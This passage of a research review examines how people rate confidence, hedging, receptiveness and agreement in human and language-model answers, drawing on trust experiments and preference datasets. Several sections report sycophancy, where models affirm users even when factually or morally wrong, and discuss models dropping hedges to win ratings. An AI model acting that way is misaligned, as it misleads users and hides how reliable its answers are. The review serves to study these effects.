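They also tested the effect outside the laboratory. On 15 October 2019, the BBC News website showed readers one of three versions of a live article, which gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the roughly 1,500 readers who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain (d = 0.19), but neither the range nor the word "estimated" changed trust in the figure or in the statisticians. These readers already thought well of the statisticians and had chosen to answer the survey, so a more suspicious audience might have responded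 differently.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number, if it had any effect, and made no difference to trust in its source. Saying that the number was uncertain, without saying by how much, could lower both. The small effect of the range is more impressive because the range was very wide and the subject was frightening. In another study of 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, ranges had a similarly minimal effect on trust in projections of future deaths.

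The evidence isn't unanimous. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier pandemic study in which people expressed less trust in scientists when an estimate of future deaths was given as a range instead of a single number. They also cite mixed results for caveats in words. Telling people "We are not exactly sure how effective" a flu vaccine will be lowered trust in the communicators, but warning them that an estimate of national income would probably change as new information arrived did not. The second caveat might have done no harm because it gave a reason for the uncertainty that had nothing to do with the speaker's competence, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

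### When a mistake comes to light

In many of these experiments, the audience could not check who was right. Results change when people learn how often a speaker is right and how confident the speaker was at the time. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied this in two experiments with witness testimony, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a case with two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and the other not. Participants first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

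Both witnesses had made an error, so accuracy alone can't explain the reversal. Tenney and colleagues think that listeners were judging calibration, meaning how well each witness's confidence matched her accuracy. When a witness is sure of a false statement, listeners learn that her confidence means little and discount her other confident claims. If she had doubts about the statement, they have reason to heed her doubts.

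In two later experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, participants chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. The researchers conclude that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they have something better, and that evidence of good or bad calibration overrides it. The confidence heuristic therefore looks more like a default for people with little information than a fixed preference.

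Overriding the default of trusting confident people seems to take some sophistication. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds, like adults, used both confidence and accuracy to judge whom to believe, but only the adults trusted informants less when their confidence did not match their accuracy.

These findings are only partly reassuring about preference ratings. The participants in the witness experiments were college students, and the researchers told them about the errors. A rater who can't check an answer doesn't learn of its errors and will usually move on to a new question before anyone finds them, so the confident answer keeps its early advantage. The experiments also show a benefit only for well-placed doubt. A witness who hedged every statement, even those she had good reason to be sure of, would be poorly calibrated too.

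### One adviser or two

Preference raters usually compare answers side by side, while each participant in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments saw only one version of the text. This could matter because a reader who sees only "between 3.7% and 4.1%" has no more precise figure to compare it with. If a rival source gives "3.9%", the range may start to look like a weakness. Gaertig and Simmons cite earlier work by Radzevick and Moore in which people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates.

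But a direct comparison doesn't always favour the bolder source. Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident of two advisers, whereas Gaertig and Simmons's participants were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice. The two results may be compatible, because people may want a forecast to be as sharp as it can be while still being believable. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, so neither claimed to know for certain which stocks would rise, and the students favoured the one whose probabilities were more extreme. An adviser who gives certain advice about a future event claims something that nobody can know.

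That explanation is a guess. If it is right, a flat statement is always believable when a factual question has a settled answer that somebody knows. An unhedged answer would then have the advantage in a side-by-side comparison, whether or not it was correct.

### Experts who admit their limits

Experts can admit the limits of their knowledge without hedging any particular claim. In Scientific American's *How Humility Can Restore Trust in Expertise*, Walker and Keating describe several studies of how people view such admissions. They asked 100 people to describe expertise in their own words, analysed about 200 Twitter posts about experts from the start of the pandemic, and had 700 people sort words connected with expertise into groups. Most people treated exceptional knowledge as the defining feature of an expert. People also often mentioned problem-solving and specialist training, but few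 mentioned humility.

Walker and Keating then tried to change this. They showed each of 200 managers a short video on the value of humble experts, the strengths of highly confident experts who get things done, or negotiation styles (the control). After watching, the managers imagined working with a legal specialist who was open about the limits of his expertise. Those who had seen the video on humble experts rated him as more of an expert than the other managers did.

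In another experiment, 240 managers with hiring experience watched a video and then read a job application for a post as a sustainability specialist. Some applications portrayed a confident candidate, and others a humble one who was open about limitations. As before, which video the managers had watched influenced how much they saw the candidate as an expert.

The legal specialist was equally humble whichever video the managers had watched, so the first experiment doesn't show whether people rate humble experts above confident ones. It does suggest that how much people value a display of humility can depend on what they have just heard about experts. The managers may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since the humble specialist came right after a video praising humility. Walker and Keating don't give effect sizes in the article, and they say they still want to know whether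 such changes last and whether valuing humility helps people notice an expert who strays beyond his field. Until someone tests the second question, it is unclear whether using the videos to make humility more popular would also make people better at finding experts.

These experiments did not test receptiveness. An adviser forecasting a football score has no opposing view to acknowledge, and Walker and Keating's legal specialist admitted his own limits but did not respond to anyone else's opinion. The penalty for saying "I am not sure" therefore doesn't conflict with the higher ratings that Isley and colleagues found for receptive rewrites.

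### What people say they look for

Experiments on a single display can't show how much it matters compared with everything else people might know about an expert. In *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists is More Credible*, Johnson (2022) asked people about 22 cues that might help someone decide which group of scientists was right. In October 2015, 534 Americans read about a scientific dispute over dark matter, dietary salt or nanotechnology. They then rated how reliable each cue was, how often they came across it, how often they had used it and whether an average American could use it. Finally, they picked the three best and the three worst cues.

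Respondents favoured the scientists' experience in the field and type of degree most. People with a strong interest in scientific disputes also favoured signs of good research, such as control groups and replication, while those with less interest gave more weight to awards and to the views of groups they trusted. The least favoured cues included whether the scientists stood to gain commercially, whether the respondent would benefit from the scientists' position, and whether the scientists were American or resembled the respondent.

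Johnson's list of cues did not include hedging or humility. The nearest cue was "precaution", which covered whether scientists tended to be cautious or enthusiastic and whether they took extreme or moderate positions. It was not among the three best or three worst cues in Johnson's summary rankings. Johnson also deliberately left out cues about individual scientists, such as how they react to challenges, which is close to the sign of expertise that Matheson recommended. The survey therefore doesn't show where open-mindedness would rank. It does suggest that a cautious manner matters less to people than experience and degrees, at least when they have information about all three. Raters of unsigned answers have no information about the writer's experience or degrees.

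The cues people say they use may differ from the ones that sway them, and such reports can be unstable. In focus groups that Johnson held before the survey, 35 people stressed precaution and the scientists' financial stake, but neither ranked high in the survey. He suggests that survey respondents may have assumed both sides had something to gain, so interests could not help them choose between the two. Many respondents also gave a cue the same rating on every scale, so the main results come from the roughly two-thirds who did so for no more than five cues. However, Johnson reports that when experiments tested eight of the cues, their influence on which side people believed had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the survey rankings, which is a strong match but based on few cues.

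The survey also bears on whether people value scientists' independence from one another. Highly interested respondents ranked replication among the best cues. Johnson defined replication as support from more than one study by scientists who are independent of each other. The share of scientists who took a position never ranked in the top three. These respondents apparently agree with Goldman that independent confirmation is worth more than the number of scientists who hold a view.

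Such people might still be open to a scientist who rejects the consensus, since they don't regard a majority as especially strong evidence. But Johnson's scenarios described one large group of scientists against another, and people could respond very differently to a lone dissenter. Independent confirmation can also be hard to recognize, even for people who value it. A reader who finds the same claim in five articles would have to trace their sources to learn whether the writers checked it separately or all copied one press release.

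## Which answers do raters prefer in existing preference data?

The experiments on lay trust mostly concerned human advisers and forecasts, but large public collections of ratings show how people choose between answers written by language models. Raters in these collections tend to choose answers that are longer, more confident, and judged more correct by an AI model. Answers that admit uncertainty lose slightly more often than they win in one collection, but not clearly in the others. Phrases that present several viewpoints make little difference to ratings.

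Nobody wrote the answers in existing preference data to test how raters respond to a single feature, so two answers that differ in confidence usually differ in length, content and quality as well. The data can show which features correlate with high ratings but not which features cause them.

### Measuring the traits that raters favour

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for finding out which traits raters favour. It starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt, from which a person has already chosen one. An AI annotator, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads each pair and marks which answer shows a given trait more, or marks both or neither. The researchers annotated 40 traits this way, including how confident an answer is and how far it states its own limits or uncertainty.

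They then compare the annotator's marks with the human choices, using a measure called strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures agreement beyond chance. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so here the formula comes to

κ = 2 × (share of those pairs in which annotator and human picked the same answer) − 1

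Strength runs from −1 to 1 and is easier to understand as a count. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024, the annotator judged that the two answers in 27% of pairs differed in how much uncertainty they admitted, and κ was −0.18. Out of every 100 pairs, then, users chose the answer that admitted more uncertainty in about 11 and the answer that admitted less in about 16. The answer that admitted more uncertainty lost by 5 in 100, which gives a strength of −0.05.

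Findeis and colleagues also analysed about 8,000 conversations from PRISM, which focuses on values and controversial topics. The percentages below, derived from their κ values, show how often people chose the answer with more of the trait, among pairs in which the annotator saw a difference.

| Trait | Arena: strength | Arena: chosen | PRISM: strength | PRISM: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | +0.16 | 58% | +0.26 | 64% |
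| More factually correct | +0.11 | 68% | +0.13 | 76% |
| More confident | +0.10 | 62% | +0.10 | 61% |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | 41% | −0.01 | 48% |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 | 13% | −0.05 | 34% |

Length has the highest strength of these five traits in both collections, but that doesn't mean people care more about length than about correctness. Nearly every pair of answers differs in length, whereas the annotator marked a difference in correctness in only 30% of Arena pairs and 26% of PRISM pairs. In those pairs, people chose the more correct answer more reliably than they chose the longer or more confident answer in pairs that differed in length or confidence. Taken at face value, the table suggests that raters reward both confidence and correctness, and correctness somewhat more.

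### Uncertainty or refusal?

Arena raters slightly penalize answers that admit uncertainty, and in PRISM the penalty is not clearly different from zero. Some of the penalty may be for refusing to answer, since a reply such as "As an AI, I can't give an opinion on that" both admits a limit and leaves the question unanswered.

In about 7 of every 100 Arena pairs, one answer refused and the other didn't. The refusing answer lost about 6 of those 7, a net deficit of 5 per 100 pairs, which is as large as the whole deficit for admissions of uncertainty. If the annotator counted every refusal as an admission, the remaining admissions won about as often as they lost in Arena, and won slightly more often than they lost in PRISM. The annotator probably didn't count every refusal this way, so people may still dislike uncertainty for its own sake, but these figures are weak evidence that they do.

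A third collection, MultiPref, gives a similar result. Its raters, who included experts, slightly favoured answers that expressed more uncertainty (+0.01), although they also favoured more confident ones (+0.06). These preferences are compatible because an answer can be firm on most points and still include what remains uncertain.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people even leaned towards uncertainty in one respect. It used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that can pick out recurring features of texts, to compare the choices of human judges with those of three AI models. Answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes instead of flexibility or "embracing uncertainty" did worse with the human judges and better with all three AI judges. "Embracing uncertainty" sounds more like an attitude to life than a hedge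 on a factual claim, so this finding and the Arena result are probably about different things.

### How far to trust an AI annotator

In the table, "more factually correct" is Gemini's judgment, and nobody checked the answers against a source. To test Gemini's labels, two of the researchers labelled 101 Arena pairs themselves for ten traits. On pairs where both they and Gemini marked a difference, Gemini's choice matched theirs 84% of the time for confidence but only 64% for correctness, compared with 50% for guessing. The ten traits did not include admitting uncertainty, so the accuracy of Gemini's labels for that trait is unknown.

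Random mistakes by the annotator would pull κ towards zero, so people would favour correct answers more strongly than the table suggests. But the mistakes may not be random. Findeis and colleagues found that Gemini tended to mark the same answers as more correct, longer, better structured and more confident. Correct answers may really have these features more often, but the researchers warn that the annotator's biases may exaggerate the link. If so, some of the apparent preference for correct answers comes from raters preferring their style.

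Annotators can also disagree about which model sounds more confident. In a separate comparison, Gemini marked OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat as less confident than the older GPT-4o (a strength of −0.12), while Claude Haiku 4.5 marked it as much more confident (+0.44). Given a disagreement that large, a strength of −0.05 for admitting uncertainty is not a firm result.

The Arena data therefore can't settle whether people reward confidence over correctness. The annotator measures confidence fairly well but correctness poorly, so comparing their measured effects on preference would tend to understate the effect of correctness.

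### What people said they wanted and what they rated highly

PRISM's participants said what they wanted from a model before they rated any answers. Chen and colleagues compared what 1,396 participants said they wanted with the ratings those participants gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models in late 2023. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's first message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100.

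Beforehand, participants had rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Being factual and informative averaged 88.7, just below being helpful and relevant at 89.6. Summarizing multiple viewpoints averaged lower, at 76.0, and ranked fifth of the seven qualities in the analysis.

To find out what the ratings rewarded, the researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text and fitted this model:

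rating = average for the conversation + sum of (weight × feature) + effect of the model + effect of the position on screen + error

Because each conversation has its own average, the weights come only from comparisons between answers that the same person rated for the same prompt. The model effect stops a feature from getting credit just because a popular model happens to have a lot of it. Each weight is the change in rating that goes with an increase of one standard deviation in the feature. Seven of the twelve are relevant here:

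| Feature | What the researchers measured | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words, on a logarithmic scale | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning between answer and prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Lines with list, heading or bold formatting | +1.93 |
| Viewpoint markers | Phrases such as "some people believe" or "on the other hand" | +0.65 |
| Validation phrases | Phrases such as "great question" or "I completely understand" | +0.09 |
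| Caution markers | Phrases such as "be careful" or "seek professional help" | +0.05 |
| Refusal language | Phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot provide" | −2.14 |

Length had more than eight times the weight of viewpoint markers, but its 5.56 points are still modest compared with the 52 points that typically separated the best and worst answers to a prompt. Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raised this to only 25.6%. These simple counts therefore don't capture most of what made people prefer one answer to another.

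Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, which removes differences in general quality between models. The weight on length fell to 1.84 but remained clearly positive, while the weight on viewpoint markers fell to 0.01. The small positive weight on viewpoint markers in the earlier comparisons may therefore have come from something else about the answers that contained them.

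The twelve features did not include hedging. The caution markers are mostly warnings about risk, not expressions of doubt, so their near-zero weight is weak evidence of how people rate phrases like "probably" or "I am not sure". Refusal language comes closer to admitting limits, and people rated answers containing it lower, as they did refusals in Arena. The penalty was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics than in ones with no set topic, perhaps because people find it more acceptable for a model to decline to take sides there.

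None of the features measures correctness either. The researchers estimated factual content by counting figures and capitalized words per 100 words, and a false answer can have plenty of both. People in PRISM say they want facts, but we can't tell from this analysis whether they rewarded correct answers.

### Looking balanced

The near-zero effect of viewpoint markers in later turns doesn't prove that people are indifferent to balance. A word list scores an answer that explains two positions carefully the same as one that adds "critics disagree" at the end. It also counts these markers whether or not the question has two reasonable sides.

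Chen and colleagues got a different result when they measured balance by people's impressions. After each conversation, participants rated how well their chosen answer summarized multiple viewpoints, and the researchers averaged these ratings for each model. Participants who cared relatively more about multiple viewpoints gave higher scores to models that other participants had found good at covering them, but did not score answers higher for having more viewpoint markers. Some raters apparently reward balance, but they judge it by more than stock phrases.

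Length seems to make an answer look more balanced. It was about as strongly associated with the impression of multiple viewpoints (standardized association of 0.09) as the viewpoint markers were (0.08), and its association with perceived factuality was also 0.09. A model might therefore seem both better informed and more open-minded by writing more.

Preferring longer answers need not be a mistake, because they have room for more facts and more positions. The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words, so many answers probably left out something useful. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% asked for shorter ones, so at least part of the preference for length was deliberate. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers' rules for sorting these comments missed many indirect requests. The preference may not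 extend to much longer answers from newer models.

### Agreeing with the user, and leaning on sources

Sycophancy is the opposite of independence from the user. According to Chen and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) found that people prefer answers that agree with the user. Newer data are more mixed. The percentages below, again calculated from Findeis and colleagues' κ values, show how often people chose the answer with more of the trait.

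| Trait | Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees more with the user | 66% | 56% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user even if factually incorrect | 65% | 46% | 32% |

When Gemini labeled one answer in an Arena pair as agreeing with the user at the expense of the facts, users chose that answer 65% of the time. This is the closest these data come to the reversal claim, though it concerns agreement instead of open-mindedness. Only about 500 of the 10,000 pairs had such an answer, and Gemini is not a reliable judge of facts, so users may sometimes have been right to prefer an answer it labeled wrong.

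MultiPref's raters, by contrast, usually chose against answers that agreed incorrectly. This may be because the prompts came from earlier collections, so the opinions in them weren't the raters' own. Arena users vote on replies to their own messages and may enjoy being told they are right. But PRISM's participants also wrote their own messages and didn't favour incorrect agreement. Many of PRISM's topics concern values, where it is harder to call anyone factually wrong, so the three collections may differ in subject as much as in who is judging.

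*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that human raters had no overall preference for flattery, choosing sycophantic answers about 50% of the time. AI models acting as judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time. Raters' preference for agreement thus seems to depend heavily on the situation, and some of the sycophancy that worries developers could come from AI judges instead of people.

The closest trait to independence from authorities in these data is whether an answer refers to other sources. Answers differed on this in only 5% to 8% of pairs. Of those pairs, people chose the answer with more references 57% of the time in Arena, 52% in PRISM and 72% in MultiPref. Citing a source is not the same as deferring to it, but these results don't suggest that raters prefer answers that don't rely on authorities.

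The collections also contain little evidence about receptiveness. The closest measure is Gemini's marks for empathy, and people chose the more empathetic answer 54% of the time in Arena and 64% in PRISM. But an answer can be empathetic without engaging with the user's argument. The validation phrases in PRISM had almost no effect on ratings, but most of them are praise or politeness. A rater who ignores "great question" might still appreciate "I can see why you would think so" before a disagreement, as the participants in Isley and colleagues' experiment did.

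### Is marking down hedges a mistake?

If the small penalty for uncertainty in Arena is real, whether it is a mistake depends on how much more often hedged answers are wrong than unhedged ones.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured this for five models that anyone can download. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For instance, a question about the chief Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They then marked each answer right or wrong and recorded whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

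The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. By Bayes' rule, a hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by the ratio of these two rates:

odds of error given a hedge = odds of error × (24.7 / 11.1) ≈ odds of error × 2.2

About 44% of the answers were wrong. The error rate was 64% for hedged answers and 40% for unhedged ones. Hedges were a stronger sign of error on the complete questions than on the incomplete ones, multiplying the odds that an answer was wrong by 2.7 and 1.7 respectively.

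A rater who can't check the facts therefore has a good reason to prefer the unhedged answer. Sadi and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for differences between questions and models, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones. When exactly one of two answers to the same question is hedged and exactly one is right, the unhedged answer is the right one about 71% of the time (2.45 / 3.45), assuming the models' errors are otherwise independent.

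Arena users chose against the more uncertain answer in 59% of the pairs that differed in uncertainty. By this standard, it is hard to call their penalty for uncertainty excessive or irrational, though the comparison is loose because the models and questions were different and many Arena prompts have no single right answer.

Hedges are still a poor way to spot errors. Raters who mark down hedged answers will catch some errors but miss most of them, because 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge (61% to 83% across the five models). Someone who tried to tell a random right answer from a random wrong one by how certain they sounded would succeed only 56% of the time, counting ties as half a success.

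The figures also depend on what counts as a hedge. The researchers grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements, so the results may not apply to mild qualifications such as "probably". Their two raters agreed only moderately on this part of the scoring at first, then reread the definitions and scored it again. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have made the models hedge less. Other models, or the same ones with different instructions, could well hedge more informatively.

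Admitting uncertainty is sometimes better than giving any answer. Asking "Which chief do you mean?" is the sensible reply to an unclear question, and a rater who marked it down as unhelpful would be rewarding a guess. When a key detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer 34% of the time, and Sadi and colleagues left these replies out of the error rates. When the models did answer, they mentioned the missing detail or stated their assumptions in only 5.7% of cases.

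Marking down hedged answers is also a mistake when the rater can check the facts. About 36% of the hedged answers were correct, and once a rater knows an answer is correct, they learn nothing more about its accuracy from the hedge. When both answers are wrong, the hedged one is usually better because it warns the reader. A rater who prefers the confident one for sounding more knowledgeable rewards the more misleading answer.

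Penalizing hedges can help a rater choose between two answers but do harm in training. Suppose a developer trained one of these models on ratings that penalized hedges, and the model stopped hedging without learning any new facts. It would still be wrong 44% of the time, but readers could no longer tell the answers with a 64% chance of being wrong from those with a 40% chance.

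## Do ratings change when only the tone of an answer changes?

Ratings do change when only the tone changes, but how much depends on the original tone. People rated blunt moral verdicts much higher when the verdicts were rewritten to sound more receptive, but only slightly preferred more receptive versions of replies that were already polite. When researchers added hedges to a model's messages, people accepted fewer of its answers, including fewer correct ones.

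Existing preference data can't isolate tone in this way, because answers that differ in tone usually differ in substance too. A matched rewrite avoids this problem. Researchers take one answer, change its wording, keep its substance and ask people to rate both versions. Whatever people think of the substance affects both ratings and drops out of the difference:

difference in rating = effect of the wording + effect of any change in substance + chance

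Comparing ratings of the original and rewritten answers isolates the effect of tone only if the rewrite leaves the substance unchanged. A larger sample reduces the influence of chance, but it can't correct for a rewrite that drops a reason or softens the conclusion.

### The same verdict in more receptive words

The experiment by Isley and colleagues comes closest, of those here, to changing only the tone of whole answers. It used 100 quarrels from Reddit posts. Fifty of the replies were top-ranked human comments and 50 came from language models, and all of them said the asker was in the wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote the human comments, and each model rewrote its own replies.

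The rewrites used four techniques from the psychology of disagreement: hedging claims, emphasizing agreement, acknowledging the other person's view and putting points positively. In an example from the instructions, the asker complains that reserved parking spaces sit empty and are a publicity stunt. The rewritten comment still opens with "You're in the wrong", then grants that the empty spaces can feel like a stunt and repeats the original reasons for having them, such as the safety of parents with young children.

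The 200 participants, recruited through the survey site Prolific, first said whether they thought the asker was in the wrong. They then saw the two replies side by side, unlabelled and in random order. They rated the quality of each reply, said which one the asker would be more likely to listen to, and chose which reply's writer they would rather ask for advice. The table gives the average advantage of the receptive rewrite over the original, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two rows use a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to 2 (definitely the rewrite).

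| Outcome | Human comments | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, all participants (seven-point scale) | 1.50 (1.33 to 1.67) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Quality, participants who thought the asker was wrong | 1.66 (1.45 to 1.86) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| The asker would listen | 1.00 (0.90 to 1.09) | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.34) |
| Would ask the author for advice | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.08) | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) |

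For human comments, the gain was at least as large among participants who agreed with the verdict (second row), so it is unlikely that participants preferred the gentler reply because they thought the asker had done nothing wrong. For model replies, the gain in quality among those who agreed was about the same as before, but its interval now includes zero. These participants still clearly preferred the receptive model replies on the other two questions.

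Length doesn't explain these results either, although longer answers tended to get higher ratings in both Arena and PRISM. The rewrites of human comments were only 6.5 words longer on average than the originals, those of model replies were 0.6 words shorter, and adjusting for the difference changed little.

However, moral advice has no answer key, so Isley and colleagues could hold the verdict fixed but couldn't establish that it was correct. Even on posts where both the top human comment and a model had blamed the asker, participants said 27% of the time that the asker was not in the wrong. Participants were also judging replies to strangers. People who have just been told that they behaved badly may care more about the verdict and less about the wording.

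### Why human comments gained so much more

The gain in quality was more than eleven times as large for human comments as for model replies. Isley and colleagues point to the originals as an explanation. Model replies were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than human comments, and the preference for a rewrite shrank as the original became more receptive. On the question about listening, that preference fell by 0.35 points per standard deviation of receptiveness. Multiplying 1.4 by 0.35 gives 0.49 points, nearly two-thirds of the 0.76-point gap between human comments and model replies. This estimate is rough because the 0.35 comes from human comments and model replies combined and may partly reflect other differences between them.

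Insults probably account for much of the rest. To measure receptiveness, the researchers had a language model score ten features of each reply, then weighted the features to match human ratings of 2,860 earlier texts. Hostility towards the other person had by far the largest weight, at −0.351, compared with 0.179 for inviting the other person to say more, 0.130 for acknowledging their view and 0.107 for hedging. Reddit comments can be very hostile, and one of the paper's examples ends by telling a parent to grow up. The researchers removed profanity before the experiment, but the instructions also let the model drop sarcasm and put-downs when it rewrote human comments. Participants may therefore have rewarded replies more for lacking contempt than for being open-minded.

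The rewrites of human comments may also have been better written than the originals, since a language model had edited only the rewrites. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites may differ in fluency. Such a difference is less likely between model replies, because the same model wrote both versions. Preference raters mostly compare polite, fluent answers from models, so the 0.13-point gain is a better guide to their behaviour than the 1.50-point gain.

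### Separating receptiveness from sycophancy

A receptive reply can easily score as sycophantic on an automated test. Isley and colleagues examined four common signs of "social sycophancy": validating the user, offering suggestions instead of verdicts, accepting the user's framing and sounding positive. Among replies that told the asker they were wrong, the more receptive ones tended to show more of these signs (a correlation of 0.64). Rewriting human comments to be more receptive also raised their sycophancy scores, although an AI judge found that 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. Training a model to score well on such tests might therefore make it less polite when it disagrees.

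To detect actual deference, the researchers compared a model's verdict on the user's own account with its verdict on a neutral version about "Person A", as described earlier. An AI judge scored each pair 1 if the model blamed the user less in the first verdict, 0 if it blamed them more, and 0.5 if the verdicts were the same. The deference score is the average. A score of 0.56 means that the share of posts where the model was easier on the user was 12 percentage points higher than the share where it was harsher (2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12).

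Telling a model to sound receptive, but to reach the same conclusion it otherwise would, raised this score from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and by somewhat more for Claude Sonnet 5.

Having the model write its ordinary reply first and then make it more receptive worked better for Gemini too. Gemini's deference score was then 0.50, which is neutral, and receptiveness rose by 2.1 standard deviations for Gemini and 1.4 for Claude. This presumably helps because the draft already contains a verdict before the model makes the tone more agreeable.

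The method may still miss some softening, because the judge ignored differences in how severely a reply condemned the asker. In one case, which the paper presents as debatable, a model told the user plainly that he was wrong to call a friend's opinion stupid, but said that Person A had acted only "slightly wrongly". The judge counted these as the same verdict. Someone deciding whether to apologize might well consider the difference substantive.

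### Agreement can pass for fairness

Participants in that experiment chose between two replies that both disagreed with the asker. People respond differently when one chatbot agrees with them and the other doesn't.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their view on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their beliefs, or one instructed to challenge them. People preferred the chatbot that validated their beliefs to the one that challenged them. They also saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased.

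They were probably right that the disagreeing chatbot was biased, since it was instructed to take the other side, but they were wrong to think the agreeing chatbot was any fairer. If supporters and opponents of gun control each find the chatbot on their own side unbiased, at least one group must be wrong.

A chatbot can seem open-minded without acknowledging other views when its user doesn't notice that they are missing. This is a problem for anyone who asks raters to reward balance. Raters may sincerely mark a one-sided answer as balanced if they share its politics, and mark a balanced answer as slanted because it includes views they reject.

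However, people can appreciate real balance. In the 2026 study *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, participants gave a balanced chatbot an average trust score of 5.49, compared with 5.17 for one that reinforced their opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The balanced and reinforcing chatbots both scored significantly higher than the opposing one.

People can also recognize sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than the others (d = 2.32). The difference in their ratings of uncritical agreement was almost as large (d = 2.17). Raters who are only asked which answer is better may never consider whether an answer is sycophantic.

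In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 participants worked on problems without such a prompt, using two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most couldn't tell the two apart, and many of those who noticed a difference attributed it to their own questions. One participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had said that a machine-learning model was overfitting, or learning quirks of its training data. The chatbot's correction was right, but the participant still believed that overfitting might not be the problem. This is only one case, but disagreeing with the user lowered the rating of a correct answer.

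### Warmth and agreement

Agreement usually comes in a friendly tone, so people might be responding to the tone rather than the agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, separated the two in an experiment with 804 people. Each person imagined being in one of four quarrels in which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it. They then read a reply that either affirmed or didn't affirm what they had done, in a style either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like.

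Affirmation made participants feel about 62% more "in the right" and about 28% less willing to make amends. The warm style had no significant effect on either. Participants also rated the affirming replies as higher in quality, even though they contradicted the forum's verdict. This advantage remained after the researchers took style into account, so a pleasant manner alone doesn't explain it.

Rathje and colleagues similarly found that one-sided facts drove the agreeing chatbot's effect on people's attitudes, while validation drove how much they enjoyed the conversation. Tone seems to affect how much people like a reply more than it affects their beliefs. Preference ratings could be more sensitive to tone than beliefs are, because raters report how much they like a reply.

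Perceived fairness may add to the harm. In a second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, affirming replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. The researchers measured this impression rather than assigning it at random, so people who were easily persuaded may have been more likely to call the adviser objective. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, participants often described the models that agreed with them as fair and honest.

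### Assertive answers and overlooked errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on tone and factual accuracy in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They asked language models to summarize news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. The models answered either with no style instruction or in one of four styles: cautious and uncertain, authoritative and assertive, in simple words, or in complex and technical language.

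Crowdworkers marked which of 1,500 answers contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Style | Error rate according to crowdworkers | Error rate according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
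| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, but the researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so either many didn't, or their checks missed many errors. Complex wording influenced them much less. They reported similar error rates for simple and complex answers, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones.

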